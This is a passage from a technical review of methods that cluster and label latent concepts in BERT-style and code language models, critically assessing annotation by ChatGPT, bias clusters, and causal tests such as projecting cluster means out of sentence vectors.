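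To reduce the errors, they kept a prediction only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.97. They ran the classifier on 2 million more sentences from the same news collection and obtained 997,195 labelled instances, or roughly one word in forty at about 20 words per sentence. The number of instances per cluster ranges from 114, for a cluster of fictional characters, to 75,166, for a cluster of adverbs ending in "-ly".

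The cut-off should have raised precision well above 75%, but Dalvi and colleagues don't report by how much. Their test measures whether the classifier reproduces the original clustering, which isn't quite the same as whether a person would give the word that label. BCN is best seen as a large set of machine-made labels based on a small set of human ones.

### Clusters that suggest bias

Alam and colleagues also intended the platform to help annotators mark bias, and the BERT study has two examples. One cluster groups words for female relatives, such as "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt", with jobs such as "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper". It also includes "housekeeping", from a headline about welfare staff that has nothing to do with women. In the other, the name "Musa" falls into a cluster of names from the Arab world, although the sentence it comes from only lists footballers who received cards.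 The player was probably Ahmed Musa, who is Nigerian. Dalvi and colleagues warn that using such groupings could be unfair, for instance if a model assessed a loan application by the applicant's name.

The "housekeeping" example is weaker evidence of a link to gender than it seems, because the word is so close to "housekeeper" in form and meaning that the two would probably be grouped together anyway. The mixture of relatives and jobs is better evidence, but those words could also be grouped because they involve looking after a home or family. One would need to know which clusters contain words such as "father" and "butler" to tell the two explanations apart.

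### ChatGPT as annotator

Hand-labelling covered about a quarter of one layer of one model. In 2023, Basel Mousi, Nadir Durrani and Fahim Dalvi used ChatGPT instead, asking it for a short label that best described a list of words. They found that 90.7% of its labels were acceptable, and in 75.5% of cases they were as good as the BCN label or better. ChatGPT also gave sensible names to some clusters that the BCN annotators had considered uninterpretable, including motorsport terms and abbreviations of US states.

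The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) provides the labelled clusters as the *Transformers Concept Net*. It covers BERT-cased, RoBERTa, XLNet, XLM-R and ALBERT, with 600 clusters for the embedding layer and each of the twelve other layers in every model, or 39,000 in total.

ChatGPT did worst on clusters whose words shared a grammatical or lexical pattern, because it tended to look for a topic. For instance, it labelled one cluster of hyphenated words "Superlative and ordinal adjectives". Mousi and colleagues corrected all the errors of this kind by asking for a string of letters that the words shared. But users wouldn't know in advance whether a new cluster needs this prompt.

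Missing context caused other errors. ChatGPT labelled amounts of money, percentages and baseball scores as "numerical data", although human annotators who could see the sentences had distinguished money from percentages. Adding ten sentences per cluster corrected 9 of 38 wrong labels. ChatGPT's content filter also blocked some requests, including one for a cluster of racial slurs. This is a serious gap if the purpose is to find bias, since offensive clusters are among those a reviewer would most want to see.

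Later work has dealt with some of these problems. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* compared labels for 500 clusters and found that GPT-4o's were often more consistent and expressive than those of human annotators. Specht and colleagues give the labelling model example sentences along with the words, and their instructions mention verb suffixes, plural endings and past tense as possible labels. They also supply the words that the studied model is likely to predict next. They instruct the labelling model to rely heavily on these predictions for late layers and to treat them as secondary for early layers.

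### Does a plausible label show what the model grouped by?

Several descriptions can fit the same cluster equally well. Among the clusters on which ChatGPT and the BCN annotators disagreed, nine have "hyphenated" as their first human label. ChatGPT's labels for them include "Tennis Scores", "Football scores" and "Location-based adjectives". "Hyphenated" may be correct for all nine, but it doesn't explain why they are separate clusters. ChatGPT's labels were counted as mistakes, but some of them are closer to what sets the cluster apart.

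Mousi and colleagues trained probing classifiers to recognise some of the labelled clusters, mostly with an accuracy of 95% or more. This shows that the vectors in a cluster are easy to separate from others, which is unsurprising because the clusters were made from those vectors. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT's labels are correct, because the accuracy would be the same if the labels were nonsensical.

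Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey how researchers produce and evaluate such labels. Most current work describes single neurons, or features found by dictionary learning, instead of clusters. A language model receives the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or feature and describes what they have in common.

The most common automated test gives this description to another language model, which predicts how strongly the neuron or feature responds to each word of a text. When Bills and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Other tests check whether the response is stronger for texts that fit the description than for texts that don't, compare the description with a known correct label, or ask people to judge it. The most rigorous tests change the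 neuron or feature and check whether the model's output shifts as the description implies. Feldhus and Kopf note that most automated measures are still correlational, and that the models writing the descriptions may be biased towards simple categories, such as names of cities, over more abstract ones.

The 90.7% for ChatGPT's labels measures their plausibility. A stricter test would use a label to predict which new occurrences of words fall into its cluster. If a cluster groups tennis scores, then tennis scores from new sentences should fall into it and football scores should not. One could test this with the BCN classifier, which assigns new occurrences to clusters.

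The new sentences should also come from a different kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron they studied in BERT's last layer. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were all questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. On average, annotators found 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four text collections.

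Bolukbasi and colleagues then replaced the neurons with random directions in the vector space. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of these cases, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. The researchers explain this partly by the fact that sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings, so almost any direction produces a group that looks coherent.

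ConceptX clusters are groups of nearby vectors, so the same effect could account for much of the 87.1% that annotators found meaningful. The labels wouldn't be wrong, since the words in a cluster are close together. But a label such as "football" may describe only the words from 2018 news that fall in a region where other texts would put different words. BCN can't rule this out, because its additional sentences come from the same news collection.

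A more radical solution is to choose the labels before training the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They compiled more than 33,000 named concepts and trained the model to use them to produce its output. This ties each name to a specific part of the computation, but it again relies on a predefined list, which clustering was meant to avoid.

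## Encoded or used: whether predictions depend on the clusters

A layer can contain information that the model never uses. Suppose the vectors for words ending in "-y" form a cluster in a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The cluster shows that the vectors contain information about spelling, but the predictions might be the same without it. Sajjad and colleagues make no claim about predictions. They divide interpretability research into work on what a model has learned and work on how it uses that knowledge in its decisions, and place ConceptX in the first group.

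To find out whether a model uses a feature, one has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies this test to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Some internal features are active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons first, but this overlap is only a correlation. The test removes the shared features and measures how far the probability of the answer drops. A drop near zero gives little reason to think the answer depended on them.

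### Fine-tuning changes the clusters

Durrani and colleagues compared the clusters of BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech, and natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

Sentiment training reduced the share of BERT's clusters that match a part of speech from 17.6% to 11.2% overall, and to less than 5% in the last layers. XLM-R's share fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. ALBERT changed most, with the share of its clusters that match a semantic tag falling from 27.3% to 5.3%. Training BERT on part-of-speech tagging instead produced top layers in which close to 84% of the clusters matched a part of speech, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the original model.

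Some clusters were also tied to one output class. Durrani and colleagues call a cluster positive if at least 95% of its word occurrences come from reviews labelled positive, and they define negative and toxic clusters the same way. The original models had none. After training on sentiment or hate speech, such clusters made up much of the last layers, and in ALBERT they appeared from layer 3 onwards. Training on natural language inference produced none, perhaps because the answer depends on how two sentences relate rather than on single words.

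The clusters of positive and negative words in the sentiment models don't show that the models rely on those clusters or have stopped using grammar. Training changes the clusters and the predictions together, so neither has to depend on the other. This is clearest in the last layer, where a BERT classifier normally computes its answer from a single vector, which belongs to a special marker at the start of the text and serves as a sentence vector. The classifier doesn't use the last-layer vectors of the other words, so clusters of those vectors can't affect the answer, however well they separate positive words from negative ones.

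In a pilot check, Durrani and colleagues also found no clear link between the number of clusters and the predictions. Negative clusters dominated BERT's last two layers, while ALBERT had more positive ones. But both models predicted "negative" for most of the 37,000 sentences tested, BERT for 69.5% and ALBERT for 64.4%.

The researchers made one intervention, which was on the input. They took words from the top five clusters for each class and added them, one at a time, to the front of a sentence that the model had assigned to the opposite class. This changed 41% to 45% of BERT's sentiment predictions and 69% to 77% of ALBERT's. In ALBERT's hate-speech model, toxic words changed up to 91.5% of "harmless" predictions to "toxic", while harmless words never changed a "toxic" prediction to "harmless".

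Durrani and colleagues conclude that the models are fragile and rely heavily on trigger words. That seems fair for sentiment but less convincing for hate speech, because a harmless sentence with a slur in front of it may well be toxic. Both tests show that the words matter, but not that the clusters do. Words from a sentiment dictionary or a list of insults might have worked just as well, and the researchers report no such comparison.

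### From an influential word to a cluster

*NxPlain* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2023) presents a web tool that connects clusters with individual predictions. The tool scores each input word with Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up each word's contribution to the change in the output. It then shows the cluster containing the most influential word. In one film review this word is "captures", and its cluster consists of positive verbs. The tool could also show whether a model groups "immigrant" with words such as "resident" or with hostile terms such as "illegal".

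*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* develops the idea into a procedure called LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), which has four steps:

1. Cluster the vectors of the training text, including the sentence vectors, separately for each layer.
2. Score the vectors of a new text by Integrated Gradients, and keep the highest-scoring ones that together account for half of the total.
3. Assign each of these vectors to a cluster, using a logistic regression classifier trained on the clustered vectors.
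4. Give ChatGPT the text and the contents of the cluster, and ask what they have in common.

For one negative review, the most influential word in RoBERTa's starting layer belonged to a cluster of favourable and unfavourable comparatives and superlatives. In layer 6, the most influential word's cluster held negative adjectives and adverbs. In layer 12, the most influential vector was the sentence vector, so its cluster consisted of whole sentences from other reviews.

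The third step is weak in the last layer. On held-out vectors from BERT's sentiment model, the classifier chose the correct cluster only 68.2% of the time, although the correct one was among its top five choices 94.2% of the time. So nearly a third of these explanations could start from the wrong cluster, though probably a similar one.

Even when every step works, LACOAT shows only that a word influenced the prediction and that the word's vector lies in a certain cluster. For example, "captures" may have influenced the prediction through a property that the other verbs in its cluster don't share.

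### Removing a cluster from the sentence vector

LACOAT's developers therefore tested directly whether predictions depend on the clusters. They took the mean vector of the most influential cluster, subtracted it from RoBERTa's last-layer sentence vector, and had the model classify the result. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after subtracting the cluster | Predictions changed by the cluster | Predictions changed by a random vector |
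|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Inference | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

This is the best evidence so far that predictions depend on something the clusters capture, though it may be something much less specific than a cluster, such as the sentiment class. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters belong almost entirely to one class, so a cluster's mean contains information about the class. Subtracting the mean removes that information along with whatever else the cluster's members share, and accuracy on a two-class task falls to about 50%. The small effect on inference fits this reading, since Durrani and colleagues found no class-tied clusters for that task. LACOAT's developers suspect instead that the relevant information is spread over several clusters.

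The random control doesn't distinguish between these readings, because a random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the sentence vector, and subtracting it leaves the class information almost untouched. A stricter control would be to subtract the mean of a different cluster from the same class. If that changed just as many predictions, the model would depend on class information rather than on the particular cluster.

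Another worry is that subtraction might produce vectors unlike any the output layer was trained on. Madsen and colleagues consider such a test valid only if the edited values stay within the range observed in the model. The random vectors offer some reassurance here, because they also produce unusual sentence vectors but hardly change the predictions.

Yu and colleagues used projection, which removes only as much of a direction as the vector contains. For a sentence vector $x$ and a cluster mean $z$, the result is

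$$x' = x - \frac{x\cdot z}{\lVert z\rVert^2}\,z$$

They compared hierarchical clustering, K-means and their own codebook. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, confidence changed by 0.48 to 0.50 on film reviews and by 0.72 to 0.73 on news stories with four possible topics, across all three methods. If confidence fell from nearly 1 to chance, the change would be about 0.5 with two classes and 0.75 with four. All three methods therefore seem to remove nearly all the information the model uses to predict the class, which would also explain why their results barely differ.

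The effect was much smaller in Llama 2, which the researchers prompted without fine-tuning. Removing hierarchical clusters changed its confidence by 0.03 on news, 0.04 on film reviews and 0.08 on toxic comments. So the larger effects come from models trained on the task being tested, while ConceptX studied models without such training.

### Concepts that span two layers

ConceptX clusters each layer separately, although a transformer carries much of its information from one layer to the next. Garg, Yu and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) that analyzing layers separately hides how concepts develop. For 12-layer models, their method assigns each layer-8 vector to one of 400 code vectors and trains a decoder to reconstruct the layer-12 vectors. The codes should therefore retain the information that later layers use, though the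 decoder also receives some layer-8 information directly.

To compare methods, they projected the concept of the most influential word out of the sentence vector and measured how far classification accuracy fell. Across the twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, the cross-layer method caused the largest drop in five, its single-layer version in two, LACOAT's clustering in three, and sparse autoencoders (a form of dictionary learning) in two.

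The gap between the cross-layer method and clustering was widest for RoBERTa on film reviews. The cross-layer method cut accuracy by 93.2%, from 87.8% to 5.9%, while clustering cut it by 28.6%. The single-layer version cut it by 92.8%, so using two layers added almost nothing here. The advantage over clustering must come mainly from how the method learns its code vectors.

An accuracy of 5.9% is also odd. The reviews are either positive or negative, so removing all information about sentiment should leave accuracy at around 50%, a drop of 43%. The classifier must still be receiving information about sentiment, but reversed, to do far worse than guessing.

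Projection can cause such a reversal. Suppose the first number in a vector represents sentiment and the second is a large component that all vectors share. A mildly positive sentence has the vector (1, 10), and its most influential word, say "superb", has the more strongly positive code (2, 10). Projecting the code out of the sentence's vector leaves roughly (−0.96, 0.19), so the sentence now looks negative. If this is what happened, a method with a drop of 93% hasn't necessarily found a more important concept than a method with a drop of 43%.

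The same effect could explain why accuracy sometimes rose. With codes learned from layers 4 and 8 of RoBERTa, removing the concept increased accuracy on film reviews from 53.7% to 70.7%. The direction removed depends on the sentence's most influential word, so removing it can add information about the class to a vector that contained barely any. Garg and colleagues instead suggest that the removal took out noise.

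The researchers used a better control than random directions alone by also removing codes that belonged to other words. With RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy was 81.9% after removing a random direction and 62.0% after removing one of these codes. Removing the influential word's own code did more damage than removing other codes in eight of the nine combinations tested. However, they preferred control codes that were far from the correct one, so it is unclear whether a similar code would have done as much damage.

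The more basic problem is that they measured accuracy with a probing classifier, a separate small network trained on the sentence vectors, so the test again measures what a layer encodes. After layer 8, RoBERTa has four more layers in which it could recover the sentiment from the other words. LACOAT's original test had faults, but it measured the model's own predictions. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that clustering one layer at a time misses what a model uses.

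### Models of code, and what user studies can show

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* applies the same steps to program code under the name CoCoA (Code Concept Analysis). Before fine-tuning, 328 of the 350 clusters in CodeBERT's last layer reached the 90% threshold. The figure was 274 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite but only 96 for UniXcoder, so not every code model scores high. Fine-tuning again shifted the clusters towards the task. After CodeBERT learned to label the syntactic role of each token, 341 clusters matched, and the share of labels they covered rose from 50% to 76.4%.

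CoCoA's developers also checked whether the clusters stay the same after rewrites that keep a program's meaning, such as renaming variables. They paired the clusters from before and after each rewrite and divided the number of tokens in both by the number in either. Their sensitivity index is 1 minus the average of this overlap, so 0 means identical clusters. The index was 0.32 for renaming variables and 0.47 for shuffling statements.

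The reported average of 0.288 includes three results for fine-tuned versions of the model, which are not rewrites. The eleven rewrites alone average 0.31. K-means results depend on the starting centres, so without a repeat run on unchanged code, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.31 is due to the rewrites. The test concerns only the grouping and does not involve predictions.

For the user study, the developers fine-tuned CodeBERT to recognise programming languages. Three researchers saw a code snippet, the prediction, the most influential token, a word cloud of its cluster, and a language model's explanation. They judged that the token alone indicated the language in 24.3% of cases. In a further 37.0%, the token was not enough but the cluster helped, which is the reported gain of 37 percentage points over word-level explanations. For example, "<" might be a comparison sign, but its cluster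 can show that it opens a block of PHP.

This way of counting can only produce a gain, because a case that the token already explained still counts even if the cluster is confusing. The explanations may also have swayed the annotators. The prompt names the programming language and asks whether the cluster helps predict it. LACOAT's developers kept the predicted label out of their prompt because ChatGPT would otherwise justify the label whether or not it was correct.

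A user study can show whether people understand an explanation and find it helpful, but not that the model relied on the cluster, since a plausible but false explanation would get the same ratings. In LACOAT's study, annotators who could see the prediction said that the cluster helped them understand it in 44 of 50 cases. Garg and colleagues set a harder task. They showed 14 annotators only word clouds for 19 film-review sentences, about half of which the model had misclassified, and asked them to guess its predictions. The annotators were right 54.1% of the time with LACOAT's clusters, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 78.2% of the time with the cross-layer codes. Even the higher figure is a correlation, because anyone can guess "positive" from a cloud of words like "fantastic" and "outstanding", whether or not the model used those words.
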